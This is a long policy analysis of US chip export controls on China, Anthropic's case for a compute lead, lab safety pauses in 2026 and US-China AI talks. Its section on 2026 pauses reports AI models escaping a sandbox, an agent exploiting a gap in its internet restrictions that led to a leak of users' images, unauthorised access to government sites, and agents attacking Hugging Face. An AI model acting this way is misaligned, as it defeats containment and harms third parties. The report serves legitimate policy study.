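A simple formula shows how a compute gap turns into a lead. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. In both countries compute grows *g*-fold a year, better methods make it *a* times more efficient each year, and everyone knows the same methods. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its compute, multiplied by its efficiency, has grown R-fold. That product grows by a factor of *g* × *a* each year, so:

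lead in years = ln R ÷ (ln *g* + ln *a*)

Take R = 11, *g* = 5 and *a* = 3. The growth rates are assumptions, close to common estimates for recent years. The lead is then 2.40 ÷ (1.61 + 1.10) ≈ 0.89 years, or 10.6 months. Now suppose that distillation lets the follower get as much from each chip as it would otherwise get from three. The effective ratio drops to about 3.7 and the lead to 5.8 months. Here are the results for the other ratios:

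| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation triples China's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (the study Anthropic cites, with tighter controls) | 10.6 months | 5.8 months |
| 16 (80,000 Hours, today) | 12.3 months | 7.4 months |
| 25 (Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia) | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |
| 50 (Huawei at 2 per cent of Nvidia) | 17.3 months | 12.5 months |

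The bottom two rows are more of a thought experiment, because they assume that China has only Huawei's chips and the United States has only Nvidia's.

Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead looks ambitious on these numbers. A 12-month lead needs a ratio of 15, which is within reach, but a 24-month lead needs 15 × 15 = 225, far above any of the estimates. Amodei asks for a lead "as large as possible", and each extra year multiplies the required ratio by 15. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

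Slower growth would make Anthropic's target easier to reach, because the follower would need longer to close the same gap. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, a ratio of 11 would give a lead of 13 months. Amodei's fourfold rate implies a lead of 21 months, assuming that budgets do not grow.

Keeping American methods secret would also help. If they took six months to reach Chinese developers, the lead would be about 2.4 months longer. Anthropic expects the lead to keep growing. It argues that developers with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods, and that AI systems will increasingly do this research themselves. Efficiency would then improve faster in the United States than in China. This is the most plausible way to reach a 24-month lead, but it also requires American companies to keep their discoveries from leaking, which they have not managed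 so far.

The formula compares whole countries, but individual companies train models. American developers compete with one another for chips and use many of them to serve customers. A Chinese company that devoted most of its chips to one large training run could get closer to American developers than the national ratio suggests.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches similar numbers by a different method. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American ones. With a ratio of 16, the formula gives 7.4 and 12.3 months. The match is encouraging but partly luck, because nobody has measured whether following the Americans triples China's effective compute, as assumed here. At the same growth rates, a seven-month difference would imply an almost fivefold increase.

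The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the controls add to the American lead. Each doubling of Chinese compute shortens the lead by about three months, whatever the starting ratio. If Chinese developers would have four times as much compute without the controls, the controls add about six months.

No one knows the right multiple, because Chinese companies are also limited by money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to keep up. A small company like DeepSeek could not have bought chips on an American scale even if the US government had allowed it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are much richer and would probably have bought many more chips.

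The historical record can't settle this either. Epoch's comparison of the two countries begins in January 2023, three months after the first broad controls, so it has no data from before them. The US lead was longest in 2024 and shorter afterwards, even as Washington tightened the rules. Critics can take that as a sign that the controls failed, but Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought before the rules changed and were finding ways around the rules.

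### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers

Anthropic cites the Supermicro case, in which the allegedly smuggled servers were worth $2.5 billion, about as much as Nvidia earned from its licensed sales of the H200 family to China in the quarter to October. Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's reported stock implied a value of about $20,000 a chip, and at that price $2.5 billion would buy 125,000 chips. The real number must be lower, since a server contains much more than AI chips. Even so, this one scheme may have moved more chips than DeepSeek was thought to own in early 2025, though only a small part of the millions that Amodei thinks powerful AI will need.

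Prosecutors have not proved the case, and the smugglers they catch are an unreliable guide to how much smuggling there is. Anthropic also points to US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. If the reports are right, smuggled chips helped train one of China's best models, but we still don't know how much worse the model would have been without them.

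Renting chips outside China is easier than smuggling them in, because they don't have to get past customs. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's richest AI developers, train even their flagship models on rented American chips, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. If so, counts of the chips inside China understate what its developers can use.

Washington has more control over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad than over chips smuggled into China. American officials cannot switch off a smuggled chip, but the operator of a data centre in Malaysia wants to keep buying from Nvidia and so has a reason to obey a new American rule and end its contract with a Chinese customer. The November rule will test how much Chinese developers depend on rented compute. If they depend on it heavily, their next large models should be late or weaker than expected. They could try to avoid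 the rule by splitting their work among smaller suppliers that each stay under the limit, although connecting distant data centres makes training slower and harder.

Chip controls do even less against distillation, which needs only access to an American model. The American company has already paid for the expensive part, the trial and error of finding out how to solve the problems, and the copy can learn from the worked solutions. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called this a shortcut that spares Chinese companies from building their own data pipelines. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation.

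Distillation might partly explain why Kimi K3 is good at coding but weak at hacking. American companies block many requests for working attacks, so a developer copying their models would get few good examples. This is a guess, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is one way to draft. Chinese developers can also adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work, buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, read research blogs, or steal secrets. Even perfect enforcement against fraudulent accounts would stop only some of these methods, and Anthropic's longer lead depends on stopping most of them. Under the formula's assumptions, ending distillation completely would add nearly five months to the lead, and halving China's stock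 of chips would add less.

### Whether the controls help China's chipmakers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls defeat their own purpose. A chipmaker improves by selling to demanding customers, who find faults in its chips and pay for the next design. Programmers also write software for the chips they have, and for years nearly everyone wrote for Nvidia's. Chinese developers with free access to Nvidia chips had little reason to struggle with Huawei's slower chips and less mature software, but the controls turned them into Huawei customers. On this view, the United States gains a few years' lead in AI but loses its hold on the Chinese chip market, perhaps permanently.

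Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but its argument that the controls lead Chinese AI companies to buy from Huawei is plausible. Anthropic replies that Beijing was trying to build a chip industry long before the controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip investment fund both began years earlier. This shows that Beijing already had the ambition, but not that Chinese AI companies would have bought Huawei's chips without the controls.

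Anthropic's other reply, that Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, is stronger. China has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories must print the finest patterns with older equipment in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. China also can't make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. These shortages result partly from American and allied controls on chipmaking machines. The ban on selling chips to China increases demand for Huawei's products, but the controls on machines limit how many it can make. Banning chip sales without restricting the machines would help Huawei, which may be why Chhabra called the controls on machines more important.

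Chinese executives say the chip shortage hurts AI developers. Anthropic reports that one executive at a large cloud company described the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China as "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Leaders of top Chinese developers have said they fear falling further behind because they lack compute. These statements deserve some weight because they contradict the official line that the controls are futile. But Anthropic chose the quotations, and executives who want more chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage. The statements are also compatible with Huang's argument, because a shortage that hurts AI developers today can still enrich Chinese chipmakers.

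The H200 provided a partial test of relaxing American controls. Beijing rationed the chips, and by July 2026 very few had arrived. If American restrictions were the main reason for China's push to replace Nvidia, Beijing should have welcomed them. It may always have intended to protect its own chipmakers. Or it may have concluded after 2022 that the United States was an unreliable supplier, in which case the controls did cause the push but lifting them no longer reverses it. Under either explanation, selling China more Nvidia chips now would do little to keep it dependent on them.

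The larger deliveries since August show that Beijing will relax its limits on imported chips when its companies need them badly enough. They also show how Beijing can let in just enough H200s to keep its AI developers competitive while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei. Anthropic fears this outcome more than any other from licensed sales.

It is harder to estimate how long China's chipmakers will need to catch up. Suppose Huawei's output is 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027, as the roadmap comparison suggests, and that percentage then doubles every year. Huawei would reach a quarter of Nvidia's output around the end of 2030 and match it in 2033. With a quarter of the compute, China would be only about six months behind, even without distillation. Reaching that level at the end of 2030 would be too late to make much difference if transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects,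 but not if it arrives in the mid-2030s.

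## Whether a lead is used for safety

Chip controls may lengthen the American lead over China, but American companies decide how to use the extra months. Anthropic's safety argument therefore also depends on developers who are comfortably ahead using some of that time to make AI safer, and not only more powerful. Until 2026, developers had done little that could test this assumption. Since then, Anthropic has rewritten its promise to pause, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have held back some of their work.

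### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It listed the safeguards Anthropic would need before its models reached each new level of danger. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

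The promise always had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

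Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead commits the company to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
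- **Its competitors are careful.** Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

Under this policy, Anthropic has a lead only if it is ahead of every competitor, and its nearest competitors are American. If OpenAI were two months behind and the best Chinese developer two years behind, Anthropic would probably have no significant lead and so no duty to delay on that ground. Chip controls could still help with the second commitment, because a careless Chinese developer near the frontier would release Anthropic from it. American competitors can at least be made to follow the same law.

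Anthropic changed the policy because it saw a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the political climate was hostile to regulation. It also thought one company might be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards. The think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

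Williams and Freund viewed the change more favourably after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old rule gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold. But they noted that a real pause would have been a more effective warning to the world than a report that finds unacceptable risk and justifies going ahead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

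### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had done so and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning to prepare the latest models for release, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also attributes the slowdown to concerns about security and alignment.

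In late September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further incidents, which Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes. An agent on a training task found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. The incidents also included unauthorised access to government websites. In early December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

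Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic had also had incidents, which Amodei called similar to OpenAI's but less severe.

The summer pauses are weak evidence for Anthropic's premise, because they came after things had gone wrong. None of these accounts gives the lead over China as a reason. The lead may have made it easier to pause, but OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman seem to have worried more about other companies than about China. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports them saying that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other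 labs applied comparable standards. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman had told staff earlier that month that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs.

Anthropic's conduct since October supports the premise better. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and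 paused the general release of new ones.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company uses its lead for safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, as a risk to investors. It released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

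Tech Trenches also mentions a longer delay. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this is the clearest case so far of a company giving up part of its lead to be cautious. But he wrote this months later, and he was describing Anthropic's own lead, not the US lead over China.

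### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wrote that the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that lead over China, which is less than the quarter he had imagined sacrificing when he spoke on ChinaTalk. But if Anthropic's nearest American rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of its lead over that company. Freedom Bunker also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. American competitors can therefore take advantage of a delay long before a Chinese company overtakes any of them.

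The delay is also small compared with the speedup from using AI to develop AI. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six of every 26 weeks and otherwise moved at twice its unassisted speed, it would still advance about 1.5 times as fast as without AI's help (2 × 20 ÷ 26 ≈ 1.5).

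Another restriction Anthropic has adopted addresses this more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would arrive between the point when AI can fully improve itself and the point when it reaches a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei says he wants for safety research. Both totals are upper limits on the delay to research, because Anthropic could keep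 using the previous model for research during each wait.

### Whether the United States could slow down alone

mtslive's *America First* argues that Washington might not need Beijing's agreement, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and an American slowdown would slow them too. Coordination among American companies might be almost as effective as a global deal, and much quicker to arrange. The paper calls this argument speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

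Several writers on AI think the United States has room to use its lead for safety. Alberto, of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considers China too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, particularly when judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. Amodei also thinks the lead leaves room for precautions, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

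The evidence on copying supports a limited version of the America First argument. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones, but they would still make progress. mtslive acknowledges that they have also developed techniques that American companies now use. A unilateral slowdown could therefore gain some time, but it could not last indefinitely.

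Another difficulty is what American companies would slow down. mtslive imagines them releasing new abilities more slowly while progress inside the companies continues. Elon Musk similarly said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold what they develop, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would protect the lead by giving Chinese developers less to copy. It would do much less to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Slowing training would reduce that risk more, but would use up more of the lead.

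### What an American slowdown would require

Even if China stayed far behind, the lead would help safety only if American companies stopped using it up by racing each other. Most of them can't slow down alone without losing customers and researchers to a rival. Amodei hopes that careful companies will shame or tempt others into copying them, which he calls a "race to the top". After Anthropic admitted independent evaluators, Altman promised to do the same, which gives some support to that hope. Yet Amodei accepts that Anthropic also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In September, Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

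Government could solve this problem by binding every company at once, but Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going, which undermines Anthropic's hope that officials would be more willing to regulate if China were further behind. He did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies at the end of September, and Amodei says that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary.

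In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) say a real slowdown would require three things. Companies must agree what to limit, which could be the abilities of models, the use of computing power, or the share of resources that goes into new systems. Someone must then check compliance, whether embedded evaluators, a government agency or the companies inspecting one another. Finally, the government must allow the companies to coordinate, turn their agreement into law so that nobody can defect, and eventually extend it abroad. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses, almost as much risk remains. He adds that Trump might be able to use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

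By early December the companies had not agreed on what to limit. Anthropic wanted waiting periods, while OpenAI proposed thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

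There has been more progress on checking compliance. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent without government backing, since they may hope for much better-paid jobs at the company they are checking. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

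### What conduct would confirm or refute the premise

The American lead was longest in 2024, two years before the companies' pauses so far. But developers had less reason for caution then, because their models were weaker. A fairer test would be whether they become more careful if the lead grows from here.

January offers an early test of the premise that a lead would be used for safety. Anthropic has said it will keep delaying pretraining if its safety work is not good enough. The premise would be considerably stronger if Anthropic published what it was waiting for, let METR confirm the result, and held to this even after Google or OpenAI released a better model. It would be weaker if Anthropic began pretraining with the work unfinished, or dropped the 14-day wait because a rival had pulled ahead.

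The November rule on rented chips and the bills before Congress may also lengthen the lead over China. If Anthropic is right, American companies will probably respond to a longer lead by testing models for longer before using them internally, devoting a larger share of compute to safety, and accepting legal limits that also bind their American rivals. If they instead keep testing times the same and train the next model as soon as they have the chips, the controls will have given them more time without making AI safer.

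## Whether the controls have worsened relations and talks on AI

Coordination advocates think the controls make China unwilling to cooperate on AI. If they are right, the longer lead that the controls produce may not be worth having. China resents the controls and has retaliated against some of them. But it has agreed to discuss AI several times while they were in force, including within weeks of new restrictions. Those talks have achieved little so far, and nobody knows how much more they would have achieved without the controls.

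### China's response to Amodei's September essay

Chinese officials and state media attacked Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the weekend it appeared and the following Monday. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, gave the clearest official answer when a reporter asked him about it. According to KPBS, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

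The commerce ministry also commented, but what it was responding to is less clear. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". KPBS instead links the ministry's remarks to a warning from the FBI and two other American agencies a few days earlier, which accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called that accusation groundless and said many AI companies used distillation.

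The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, used the harshest language. Its editorial said the essay was full of measures to contain China and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The paper is often more combative than the ministries, and its editorials do not commit the government to anything.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own essay that weekend about the dangers of AI. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk, and he mentioned Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology. Amodei fears the same thing from Chinese AI, as the security dilemma would predict. Chen fears what American models can do, so he would probably have this fear even without chip controls.

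The Global Times also interviewed three people outside the government, and Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) repeats their comments. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation while also wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance thought Amodei was partly trying to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies had strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it was.

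A state newspaper chose these three, so their comments are weak evidence of how common such views are among Chinese researchers. But Xiang describes the essay accurately, since Amodei wrote that his measures, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, raised a similar problem. She said that from Beijing's perspective it was unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to compute.

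Rivals have reached agreements under export controls before. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, the West had been restricting exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for more than two decades. But the Soviet Union could build its missiles without Western parts, while China still needs American chips to compete in AI. China therefore has more reason to see the controls as an attack on its AI development, which Amodei wants to slow.

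### Retaliation

Retaliation is better evidence than angry statements that the controls have damaged relations, because a government loses little by making such statements. China is well placed to retaliate because American manufacturers depend on its minerals. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

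China's first responses to the chip controls were fairly mild. In December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization. In October 2023, three days after the second round of controls, it announced that exporters of some graphite products would need licences, but it did not present this as a response to the controls.

China responded more forcefully in December 2024. The day after the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in chips and weapons. It also tightened checks on graphite exports and stopped all sales of dual-use goods to the US military. *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), from the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, says that most observers saw the measures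 as retaliation for the new chip rules.

China's rare-earth restrictions of 2025 alarmed American industry more, but chip controls did not cause the first of them. China restricted seven rare-earth elements in April, when tensions were rising over the tariffs Trump had just announced on imports from around the world. The cause of the wider restrictions it added in October is less clear. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China's commerce ministry complained about this export control, which covered far more than chips, and about new American port fees on Chinese ships.

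Trump and Xi settled much of this dispute in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October restrictions and its ban on minerals for a year, and the United States suspended the BIS ownership rule. China's ban on dual-use sales to the American military stayed in force.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips tested the truce. Guo called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two countries, but neither specified which. If Chinese officials really believe this, they would have less reason to trust an American promise to slow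 down AI development, which could harm talks on AI.

Yet a week later China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, described this as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had only extended the suspension by two months, to roughly when the tariff truce runs out, and had not dismantled its own system of export controls.

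China may have held back for reasons that have little to do with AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials see the new curbs as the work of one faction in Washington and want to keep Trump on their side. She says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that restoring the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. Another sign that pressure for tighter rules might ease came hours before the extension, when Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive with Trump's help, after resigning earlier that month. China's restraint shows that it valued the truce more than immediate retaliation, but it can still use the ban later.

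### Agreements reached while the controls were in force

If the controls made cooperation on AI impossible, the two governments should have agreed on nothing since October 2022. They have in fact reached several agreements, some of them close to a tightening of the controls:

| Date | State of the chip controls | Agreement or meeting on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Tightened four weeks earlier | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that their officials will discuss AI |
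| May 2024 | In force | Officials hold the talks in Geneva |
| November 2024 | In force; tightened two weeks later | Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | H200 sales allowed since January | Presidents Trump and Xi agree to new talks on AI safety |
| September 2026 | H200 sales still allowed | Trump and Xi agree on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue |
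| November 2026 | Tightened days earlier | Trump and Xi agree, according to Bessent, that humans must stay involved in military decisions |

The Geneva talks lasted a day and produced no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office. Chinese officials used part of the talks to protest against American restrictions on their AI industry. Advocates of coordination can reasonably object that the controls took up some of the little time the two sides had, though China attended despite them.

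The statement on nuclear weapons was narrow, but it required a new commitment from China. The United States had already said in 2022 that a human would take part in any decision to use its nuclear weapons. China had made no such public commitment until this statement, two years into the controls. New American chip rules and the Chinese minerals ban followed within three weeks, but neither government withdrew the statement.

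Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Trump and Xi arranged new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The two countries' presidents had last agreed on AI 18 months earlier. Former officials told Chow that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

Before the talks, China's state television published what many observers took to be China's conditions. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes them. Under these conditions, the two governments should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict Chinese models. The broadcaster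 also attacked Anthropic by name and asked whether Washington should first investigate the company and subject it to outside audits.

Neither condition requires the United States to lift its chip controls. China could still use the distinction between security and competition to object to the controls, because it believes their real purpose is competitive. The Center for American Progress thought the demand about American companies was mostly met, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. It wanted both governments to avoid spending the whole meeting on export controls and distillation, which suggests it thought they might.

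The talks went ahead despite the quarrel over Amodei's essay. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the latest trade consultations. The ministry counted only dialogues held under that arrangement, so it excluded the Geneva talks. When AI is part of trade negotiations, the same officials discuss it alongside tariffs. They can exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, but a dispute about one can also stall the other.

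At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry said they had also agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. The White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China then called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

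If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake by quickly letting Beijing know that it was not under attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which were serious enough to pass on. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that much would also depend on who answered at each end.

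The September agreement covers only part of what the Center for American Progress had wanted. The Center had asked for an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a promise by both countries to publish their research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The agreement's incident channel corresponds to the red phone, and the dialogue could take up pacing, but neither government committed to slowing anything down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He attributed the difficulty to the overall competition over AI, which includes the chip controls.

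### What the November summit produced

Bessent expected the November exchange to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that officials would hold a dialogue on AI safety around the Shenzhen summit, and that the dispute over chips might affect it. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, but Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI on 19 November. According to the Chinese account of their meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on it.

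Bessent announced the main result in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

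The Chinese version is vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi had used similar words before the September talks, when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China sponsors. So it is hard to tell whether he conceded anything new in Shenzhen.

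Some of the resistance to a stronger agreement comes from Washington. Trump told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted reasonable rules for AI safety, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But in Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In September, Bessent had ruled out a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". Even if the chip controls disappeared, China would be negotiating with an American government that doesn't want strict limits.

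None of the agreements since 2023 has required either country to give up much. A hotline and a promise to keep humans in charge are useful, but they don't reduce either country's computing power or delay any model. These agreements show that the controls don't make all cooperation impossible, but not whether the controls would prevent an agreement to slow AI down, which would require both countries to give up far more.

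### The easing of controls as a test

Talks on AI revived after Washington relaxed the controls. Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, and within ten months he and Xi had agreed to new talks, a dialogue and an incident channel. Those who blame the controls for the earlier lack of progress might take this as confirmation.

But relations had begun to improve before the H200 decision. The truce in Busan came more than a month earlier, so better relations may have led Trump to relax the controls, not the other way round. The relaxation also gave China little that it wanted at first. The controls on chipmaking machines stayed in place, and China was turning the chips away, so it is very unlikely to have agreed to talks in May in return for them.

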